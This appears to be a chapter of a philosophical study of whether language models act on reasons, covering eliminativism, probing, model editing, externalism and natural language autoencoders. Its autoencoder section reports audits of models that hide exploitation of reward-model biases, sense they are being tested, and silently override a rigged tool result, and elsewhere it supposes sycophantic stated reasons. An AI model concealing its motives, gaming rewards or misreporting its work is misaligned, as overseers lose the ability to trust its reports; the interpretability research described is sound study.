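To test the stated reason "because it is nearer your work" by intervention, researchers look for a part of the network that represents nearness and a separate part that represents price. These parts may not exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some networks have no such separate parts, and that if human minds work like those networks, people have no beliefs or desires.

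Their conclusion is a form of *eliminativism*, the view that the things some theory describes don't exist. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and when they found a better theory, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. But people can reject a theory and still believe in the things it describes. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, and nobody concluded that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They ask whether the new theory describes anything similar enough to the old theory's objects to be identified with them.

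### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the thesis that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause behaviour and other attitudes. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain, lose or use one of them without the rest. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some emails and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to make her go to the office. Common sense allows that only her desire to talk to her assistant caused her to go this time. Whether the model recommended flat A for its nearness or its price is the same kind of question.

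Older computer models of memory fit this picture. In a "semantic network", each stored proposition has its own node, so a programmer can delete one proposition or check whether a search reached it. Ramsey and colleagues used a small neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on coded versions of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also got some new propositions right, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

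No part of Network A stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Adding this proposition to a semantic network would have meant adding one node, but Network B's weights differed from Network A's throughout. They also argued that the many possible networks storing "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe. Psychologists, by contrast, generalise about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

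Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no functionally discrete parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

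The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues left open whether human minds work this way. With a language model, the network is the system itself, not a theory of it, so we can ask directly whether it resembles Network A.

### Causes without parts of their own

Egan denies that the second step follows from the first, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects. She points out that geneticists say the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease, even though its molecules may not form a significant unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a single cause in psychology even if an untidy collection of weights and activations realizes it. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one representation can be added or deleted although it is distributed.

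Egan thinks that the common-sense understanding of belief includes no assumption about how beliefs are realized. Six-year-olds are good at explaining what people do by what they believe and want, and there is no evidence that they have opinions on whether these causes occupy separate parts of the head. The common-sense understanding does require that the causes of behaviour be internal. If Martians moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, the robot might behave just like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

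It may also be a mistake to expect one stored item for each belief, even in people. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She can't have stored all of these separately. Defenders of stored beliefs reply that she stores a few "core" beliefs and can quickly derive the others. However, anyone who knows the rule about adding digits can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't believe this until they have done the sum. Schwitzgebel adds that no evidence separates the core beliefs from the rest. If he is right, the lack of a stored item for each belief is no reason to deny that a network has beliefs.

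These replies show that a network could have reasons without a separate part for each. But the woman can't learn from them which of two reasons was active when the model answered her. She could learn that only if the state of treating nearness as a reason differs from the state of treating price as one in some way that affects what the model does, even if both are spread over the same neurons.

### What researchers have found since 1990

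Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that networks might store propositions discretely in a way nobody had noticed. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Interpretability researchers have since found partial examples.

Information can be spread over every neuron and still be separable. In the earlier two-unit network, each unit mixed nearness with price, but rotating the activations separated them. Trained networks sometimes work similarly. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could determine from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per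 cent. Chalmers stresses that when researchers altered the pattern for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network therefore had a state that researchers could change separately, that had a fairly clear meaning and that affected behaviour.

Some critics of Ramsey and colleagues identified beliefs with patterns of activation. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years, while an activation lasts only as long as the network is processing the relevant input. This is a good objection to identifying *standing* beliefs with activations, but it doesn't apply to a reason state, which needs to last only long enough to affect the recommendation. Ramsey and colleagues also pointed out that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. But one pattern can have several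 components, just as one place on a map has both a latitude and a longitude.

To represent that A is nearer, a network must also connect *nearer* with A and not with B, which researchers call *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that when a language model binds two concepts, such as a person and a country, their vectors share values in a particular set of dimensions. In 2024 Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, countries and binding to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, but the method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers have prepared for in advance.

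Standing beliefs would have to be in the weights, where the evidence is more mixed. Budding uses a test from the philosopher Martin Davies, who held that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single mechanism, a *causal common factor*, handles all the cases the rule covers. A network could correctly complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" either by memorising separate answers or by using a common mechanism. Editing the common mechanism would change both answers, while editing one memorised answer would leave the other unchanged. When Meng and colleagues edited the tower's location in a network, the change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts intact. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor.

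Davies doubted that networks could pass his test. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", and he saw no shared property that could cause one mechanism to process both. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close to each other. Egan instead denies that common sense requires people to use the same internal item whenever they think about coffee.

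Two findings limit what the editing experiments show. Chalmers notes that a model edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer where the fact had seemed to be stored, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a belief.

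Researchers have also revised their claims about *truth directions*, which are directions in a network's activations that separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Some early probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then found a clearer linear structure in larger models, and could make a model treat a true statement as false by intervening on that structure. Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Friedman and Duede judge that there is still no consensus about whether these models have beliefs.

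Single neurons may also be easier to interpret than people expected in 1990. Ramsey and colleagues limited their argument to networks whose hidden units have no comfortable interpretation. If Goodfire's preliminary audits are right that most neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, then Qwen3-32B is not such a network. The argument's first premise now looks false for simple facts such as the colour of a square. But a neuron that responds to travel times is very different from a state of treating nearness as a reason, and researchers have much less evidence that networks contain discrete states of the second kind.

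### When a state represents something

A discrete state must also be *about* nearness. On the weakest notion of representation, which *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes from stricter ones, any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate then represents how excited they are. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this kind of information as the difference between two entropies, where entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is:

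$$I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Let $X$ be whether A is nearer, with each answer equally likely, and let $Y$ be an internal state that matches the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer that is. Then $H(X)$ is 1 bit and $H(X\mid Y)$ is about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about $X$, whether or not later layers use it.

Jacqueline Harding, who developed the causal abstraction account of computation with Geiger and Icard, therefore proposes three conditions for representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that, under these conditions, a pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern could *mis*represent the property. Researchers can test the first condition with a probe and the second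 with an intervention. To meet the third, the state must be capable of being wrong and having effects that fit the error. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that nearly always solves the puzzle about matching pairs. If it gives a wrong answer because the relevant part registered two different objects as the same, it is natural to say that this part misrepresented them. Similarly, if the bus times are garbled, the model might register A as nearer when it is farther away, and therefore recommend A.

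Chalmers thinks the possibility of error is more a test of whether a theory of representation is adequate than a way to find out what a state represents. Yetman replaces it with a requirement that the information help the system behave *robustly*, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour. The system must also use the state for what it represents. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not its information about the streets. Yetman doesn't require success, since a person who always holds the map upside down still has a map, even though they reliably get lost.

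Any version of these conditions can show only that a state represents something, not that it is a reason. A state could meet all of them for "A is nearer" even if the model used it only to answer questions about bus times.

### From active concepts to a log of reasons

Chalmers calls the search for a system's propositional attitudes *propositional interpretability*. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system takes in the details of an AI system's algorithm and its states, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists its attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, the judgement that moving the queen to a certain square will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. *Reason logging* adds links from earlier attitudes to later ones that they helped to produce. A log for the flats might look like this:

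| | Entry | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgement: A is nearer the office than B | The listings |
| 2 | Judgement: A is cheaper than B | The listings |
| 3 | Goal: find the woman a short commute | Her request |
| 4 | Action: recommend A | 1 and 3 |

The model has information about the rents, but the log contains no link between them and the recommendation. If the log is right, the correct explanation is "because it is nearer your work", not "because it is cheaper". Chalmers also proposes *mechanism logging*, which would record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. One such entry would be the claim that holding $v$ realized the model's treatment of nearness as a reason.

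Current methods supply only parts of this. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express an activation as a short list of active features, can produce a running list without researchers specifying the features in advance. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine, and some of the listed features may not be concepts the model is using. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature that is active when Claude is being sycophantic, and Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

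Even if researchers establish that the model represents the whole proposition that A is nearer, they still have to find out which attitude the model has to it. Probes don't easily distinguish a judgement from a supposition or a goal, because researchers train them on statements labelled true or false and have no comparable labels for goals. Newer methods that describe activations in words can name an attitude, but they could name the wrong one.

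Friedman and Duede further distinguish believing something from *accepting* it for practical purposes. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with the stakes, whereas acceptance may depend on them. The model may work from the listed travel times in a casual conversation, but not if the woman is about to sign a two-year lease. A probe used in the casual conversation could easily give the same result whether the model believed the times or only accepted them.

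### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

All of this assumes that a reason corresponds to some state inside the network. *Interpretationists* deny that it must. On this view, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A system then acts on nearness if its behaviour fits a certain pattern, such as recommending the nearer flat across a range of rents, asking for missing travel times, and switching to B when the office moves.

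For an interpretationist, two networks that fit the same pattern have the same reasons, even if their internal workings are quite different. This doesn't rule out token identity, since an interpretationist can still hold that the model's coming to treat nearness as a reason was some event in the network. But that event need not involve a vector like $v$, so failing to find one would not show that the model had no reason.

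Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models' behaviour is orderly enough. It is natural to use beliefs and goals to describe how coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in wording can also produce very different behaviour, which makes a single underlying goal harder to see. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. If so, the woman's model may have told her "because it is nearer your work" since it expected her to like that explanation.

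Friedman and Duede also want researchers to start from behaviour, though they don't claim that reasons are only patterns in behaviour. They borrow an argument from neuroscience. Nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who already knows about flight can ask useful questions about feathers. Their other example is the weakly electric fish, which navigates by producing an electric field. Scientists had tested its responses with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching it hunt, they realised that prey produce narrower signals. When they applied these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

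Friedman and Duede apply this to a study by Williams of whether language models have intentions. When a model writing a rhyming couplet has settled on a final word, other possible rhymes may still influence how it writes the line. Williams takes this to suggest that the model isn't committed to its choice in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that good planners keep a backup plan in mind and let it affect how they carry out their first plan. The same activations fit both readings, but observing what the model does in many settings might help decide between them.

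In the flat example, researchers would vary the model's instructions, the wording of the request, the tools available and the earlier conversation. They could keep the evidence the same and mention the two-year lease. If the model stops relying on the listed travel times, it had probably only accepted them. These tests seem a good way to find out what to look for inside the network, but they can't replace examining it. The woman wants to know which consideration produced one past recommendation, and two systems that behave alike in every test so far may have reached it differently. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Egan's robot raises a problem specifically for interpretationism. A chatbot whose replies were typed by a hidden employee would show all the right patterns of behaviour, but the reasons would be the employee's.

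### More than one interpretation of the same behaviour

Interpretationism also faces the problem that several interpretations may fit equally well. The model's recommendation makes sense if the model believes that A is nearer and wants the woman to have a short commute, but equally if it believes that A is farther away and wants her to have a long one. We would normally reject the second interpretation because the model's stated reason is that A is nearer. But that assumes that by "nearer" the model means nearer. An interpreter has to work out a system's meanings along with its beliefs and desires, and could adjust all three together so that the second interpretation still fits.

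*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses the indeterminacy of interpretation to argue against thought logging. W. V. Quine and Davidson both held that the evidence can fit more than one interpretation, even when we require an interpretation to make the system largely rational. If incompatible sets of beliefs and goals satisfy every constraint, a thought log has no unique set to recover, and its contents will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

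This problem could remain even if everyone agreed on the algorithm, so it is different from the problem of several algorithms fitting one network. How much it matters depends on how the rival logs differ. Temperature logs in Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in every entry but record the same weather, and some rival logs may differ in a similarly harmless way. Others would differ on whether rent affected the recommendation.

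Researchers can constrain interpretation further by using evidence beyond behaviour. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behavioural evidence, with David Lewis's, who may use all the physical facts. For an AI system, those facts include the weights, the activations and the training history. Suppose the internal state that the perverse interpreter calls "A is farther away" carries the information that A is nearer, and arose in training because it helped the network predict text about short journeys. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation, but only for someone who accepts that information and history help determine content. A strict interpretationist would say that information and history matter only through what they imply about behaviour.

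### The same computation in different surroundings

Information about a system's insides may still not be enough to determine what its states are about. *Externalism* is the view that this depends partly on the system's surroundings. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. An Earth person's word "water" refers to H₂O, while their twin's refers to XYZ. When each thinks "there is water in the ocean", they have different beliefs, even if nothing relevant inside their heads differs.

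Two copies of a language model can likewise be in the same computational state but have different reasons. Suppose a woman in Leeds and a woman in Cardiff send the same text, with two flats labelled A and B and an office at 12 Station Road. Two copies of the model, run under the same settings, go through the same activations and give the same answer, "because it is nearer your work". But one recommendation is about a flat in Leeds and the other is about a flat in Cardiff. If the Cardiff bus times are out of date, the reason given to the woman in Leeds may be true and the reason given to the woman in Cardiff false. The difference here is in which flats the text concerns, rather than in the meaning of a general word such as "water".

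Some philosophers explain such differences by causes. A photograph of one identical twin looks equally like her sister, but it is a picture of her because she was in front of the camera. A language model has never visited either flat, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a longer causal chain may be enough. The flat in Leeds led a landlord to write a listing, and the listing led to the activations.

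If externalism is true, a *type* of reason that concerns a particular flat can't be identical to a type of activation, since the Leeds and Cardiff models share their activations. But token identity is still possible. The Leeds model's holding $v$ could count as a reason concerning a flat in Leeds because of its causes, just as an injury counts as a burn because of its cause. Someone who accepts Kim's account of events would disagree, because having a reason about a flat in Leeds and holding $v$ are different properties.

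Chalmers holds that every mental state has *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal states, as well as "wide" content, which depends on its surroundings. On this view, the twins can share the thought that the clear liquid around here fills the ocean. The two models could likewise share something like "the flat listed first is nearer this user's office".

Narrow content is what an engineer needs to predict the output, since the two models will respond in the same way to every change in the text. It is less useful for checking whether the advice is correct, because that requires knowing which flats the advice concerns. Narrow content is also hard to state, because the meanings of our words "liquid", "flat" and "office" may depend on our surroundings, so a description that uses them may not be entirely narrow. Chalmers suggests a compromise in which interpreters use facts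 about the surroundings when they have them and descriptions when they don't. That seems workable for the flats, since an address is usually available.

Narrow content would not restore a general type identity between reasons and activations, because a model with different weights could represent the first flat as nearer this user's office without $v$ ever occurring in it.

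## Methods that put activations into words or reasons

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a network represents flat A as nearer only if they have thought of nearness in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no such guess, because it takes an activation and produces a few sentences of English about it. Even if the sentences for $v$ included "choosing the flat closer to the office", that would not by itself show that the activation and the stated reason were the same thing.

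### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call their method a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA, the code is English text. The method uses three copies of one language model:

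1. The *target model* reads some text, and researchers record its activation $h$ at one position in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbaliser* receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ inserted where the embedding of a word would normally go. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and outputs a vector. It sees neither $h$ nor the original text.

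Training changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor, but not the target model, to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to $h$.

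Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both parts on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. The objective itself does not require the description to be true, or even readable.

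### What auditors found with it

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and had another model judge whether each description referred to being tested. They flagged a response if at least one description did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flagged responses on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

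Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers tried to change that belief. The measure mostly fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that this shows only that *some* state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that registered artificial-sounding prompts would respond the same way. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also came out positive, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations, so the NLA had apparently picked up the subject of testing rather than a belief that a test was under way.

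A second experiment was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered this common motive behind the model's odd behaviour. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions may have drawn on information about the biases in its own weights rather than in the activation.

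There is separate evidence that verbalisers do use information from activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an unchanged verbaliser to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. All three versions were given the same text, but the verbaliser's descriptions differed, so the descriptions can't have reflected the text alone.

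Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it chose 491 because it had worked out that answer beforehand. The researchers then traced the influence of features inside the model and found that the earlier calculation did outweigh the tool's result.

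### Descriptions with false details

NLAs often invent things. When the model was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, report that claims by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were plausible in 64 per cent of cases when they concerned the theme of a text, but in only 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

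The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of them and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support over 75 per cent of each one's claims. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

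Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions. This is sensible but helps little with the flats. An NLA would probably get the theme of the woman's conversation right, which is advice about housing. But whether the model relied on distance rather than price is a detail, and it concerns the model's processing, so nobody can check it against the text.

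### What a good round trip proves

A description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation carries much information about that activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not show the description is true. They distinguish *identifying* a state from *characterising* it. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did. Similarly, given the description "the text compares two flats, and the model prefers A because it is nearer", the reconstructor might rebuild the right activation from the first half alone. The second half could then be false without lowering the score.

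Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by checking which of two descriptions let the reconstructor produce a closer match to the real activation. The correct description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When it was compared with a copy in which one claim had been altered, it gave the closer match only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error included chance. One such alteration changed "trademark" to "copyright", which made a claim about the user's request false. Altering a claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for using a description of another conversation.

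The experiment assumes that the original description was true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 per cent of claims from Anthropic's released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted, so some comparisons may have been between two false statements. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result without that assumption, by altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them, which is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter.

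Zhang and Turner trained an NLA in the usual way, except that they asked Claude to make its initial guesses false. After joint training, the NLA scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. A few true fragments may account for most of this score, since even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Either way, a reader could not have told from the scores alone which NLA to trust.

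### The private-code objection

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop conventions that nobody else knows. If the verbaliser wrote "lemon" whenever nearness was decisive, and the reconstructor learned to decode it that way, the text would carry the same information as the vector and every round trip would succeed, but the text wouldn't mean what it says in English. This worry is realistic because, in early experiments without the initial guesses, some of Anthropic's NLAs drifted into garbled text while their scores went up.

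One test is to reword the descriptions, because a code that relied on particular words should fail when those words are replaced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. When Denamganaï had an outside model do the rewording, the median loss was 2.1 per cent of the distance to a description of another conversation, although one rewrite in 20 lost more than a quarter of that distance. Dingeto also found that reconstruction still worked after paraphrase but failed when the content words were hidden.

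These results are evidence against a code in the choice of words, but a code could also be in the meanings. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the office is close by" whenever price was the deciding factor. A French translation would preserve the false claim, and the reconstructor could decode it just as well. Zhang and Turner suggest that their NLA may have worked partly this way, making false claims that varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn.

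Dingeto's method can detect such a code. Dingeto tested small artificial networks in which the true contents of every activation were known, and found false wording that reconstruction depended on in all five runs of standard training. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect. Nobody has shown that the released NLAs contain codes of this kind, but the paraphrase tests don't rule them out.

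### Editing the description to change the behaviour

Editing the descriptions gives better evidence that their words have their ordinary meanings. In the rhyme about the carrot, descriptions of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line as intended, most often with "mouse" or "house".

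Another edit concerned something like a reason. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't simply have made the word "odd" more likely.

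If "rewarded" had been an arbitrary signal, we would have had no reason to expect that editing its English meaning would have the matching effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state has some causal connection with the choice, but point out that it needn't be a belief about rewards. The added vector might act like a new instruction, and a model with only a disposition towards even numbers could respond in the same way.

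The rebuilt activations are also imperfect substitutes for the originals. When the researchers *replaced* Opus 4.6's activation in the rhyme with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

### Whether the English is a translation

A translation should preserve differences that affect whether a statement is true. NLAs partly meet this requirement. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they handle word analogies in a way that suggests the parts of an activation correspond to parts of a description. But their descriptions tend to keep the subject and get most of the details wrong, so they are poor translations.

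An NLA could also describe everything the model represents and still leave out which part mattered. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. The model saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark was the cause. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor a better design helped, although the better design improved most other scores.

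Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. NLAs and several similar tools did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. Stated reasons have implications about what the model would have done in other circumstances, so a method for reading reasons would need to succeed at this task.

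In the same study, however, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. NLAs can therefore reveal information in a model's activations that is missing from its answers.

On present evidence, an NLA's description is a useful correlate of an activation and a source of hypotheses, but not yet a reliable translation. It has some causal support where researchers have edited it successfully. Even a good translation would not by itself establish that a stated reason is identical to a computational state, since "closer to the office" might describe what $v$ represents perfectly even if later layers did not use $v$.

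### Neurons that speak for propositions

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a more mathematical method, which gives each neuron a number for how strongly it "speaks for" each proposition. They offer it as a first step towards the propositional interpretability that Chalmers wants.

Researchers first choose a set of situations, such as a sample of inputs. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. A neuron's *reasons vector* $x$ lists its activation in each situation. Suppose someone starts with probabilities $b$ for the situations. On learning $x$, they should multiply the probability of each situation $w$ by $e^{x_w}$ and rescale, so that the probability of a proposition $P$ becomes

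$$b'(P)=\frac{\sum_{w\in P}e^{x_w}b(w)}{\sum_{w}e^{x_w}b(w)}.$$

The strength with which the neuron speaks for $P$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of $P$ have changed:

$$D=\tfrac12\log\left(\frac{b'(P)/b'(\neg P)}{b(P)/b(\neg P)}\right).$$

Take four possible pairs of listings, all equally likely, and two invented neurons.

| Listings | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
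| A is nearer and cheaper | 2 | 2 |
| A is nearer but not cheaper | 1 | 0 |
| A is cheaper but not nearer | 0 | 2 |
| A is neither | −1 | 0 |

For the first neuron and the proposition "A is nearer", the top two rows contribute $e^2+e^1\approx10.11$ and the bottom two $e^0+e^{-1}\approx1.37$. The odds rise from 1 to $e^2\approx7.39$, so the strength is 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "A is cheaper". One neuron can therefore support two propositions to different degrees, which suits networks whose neurons have several functions. The second neuron supports "A is cheaper" with strength 1 and "A is nearer" with strength 0.

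These numbers depend on the sample. Suppose that A is both nearer and cheaper in 40 per cent of cases, neither in another 40 per cent, and the other two combinations make up 10 per cent each. The second neuron still responds only to price, but it now counts in favour of "A is nearer" with strength 0.49. Its value is good evidence about distance because the nearer flats in this sample are usually the cheaper ones.

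Interventions can help separate such correlations from causes. Hornischer and Leitgeb asked the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. In its last layer, they found the five neurons that counted most towards "positive" and pushed them far in the opposite direction, while setting the five that counted most against it to their average values. This flipped 97.9 per cent of correct "positive" answers to "negative", and the corresponding change flipped 98.6 per cent of correct "negative" answers.

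The neurons can clearly control the answer, but the interventions changed their values drastically. The first intervention, for example, would change a neuron's value from 2 to −9 if its average was 1, which may put the network in a state it never enters by itself. It is also possible that neurons in the last layer affect only the choice between two answer options. However, similar interventions made the model's free writing about the film *Titanic* noticeably more positive or negative.

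Even with better interventions, a "reason" in this formal sense would not be the reason an agent acts on. Hornischer and Leitgeb say they mean *epistemic* reasons, which are reasons to believe something. Black clouds, for example, give a person who sees them a reason to believe it will rain. Likewise, the first neuron gives an observer a reason to believe that A is nearer. The researchers chose the probabilities that the neuron changes, rather than finding them in the network as beliefs. The network would have a reason of its own only if its later layers used the neuron's value as information about distance, and that information counted in favour of A.

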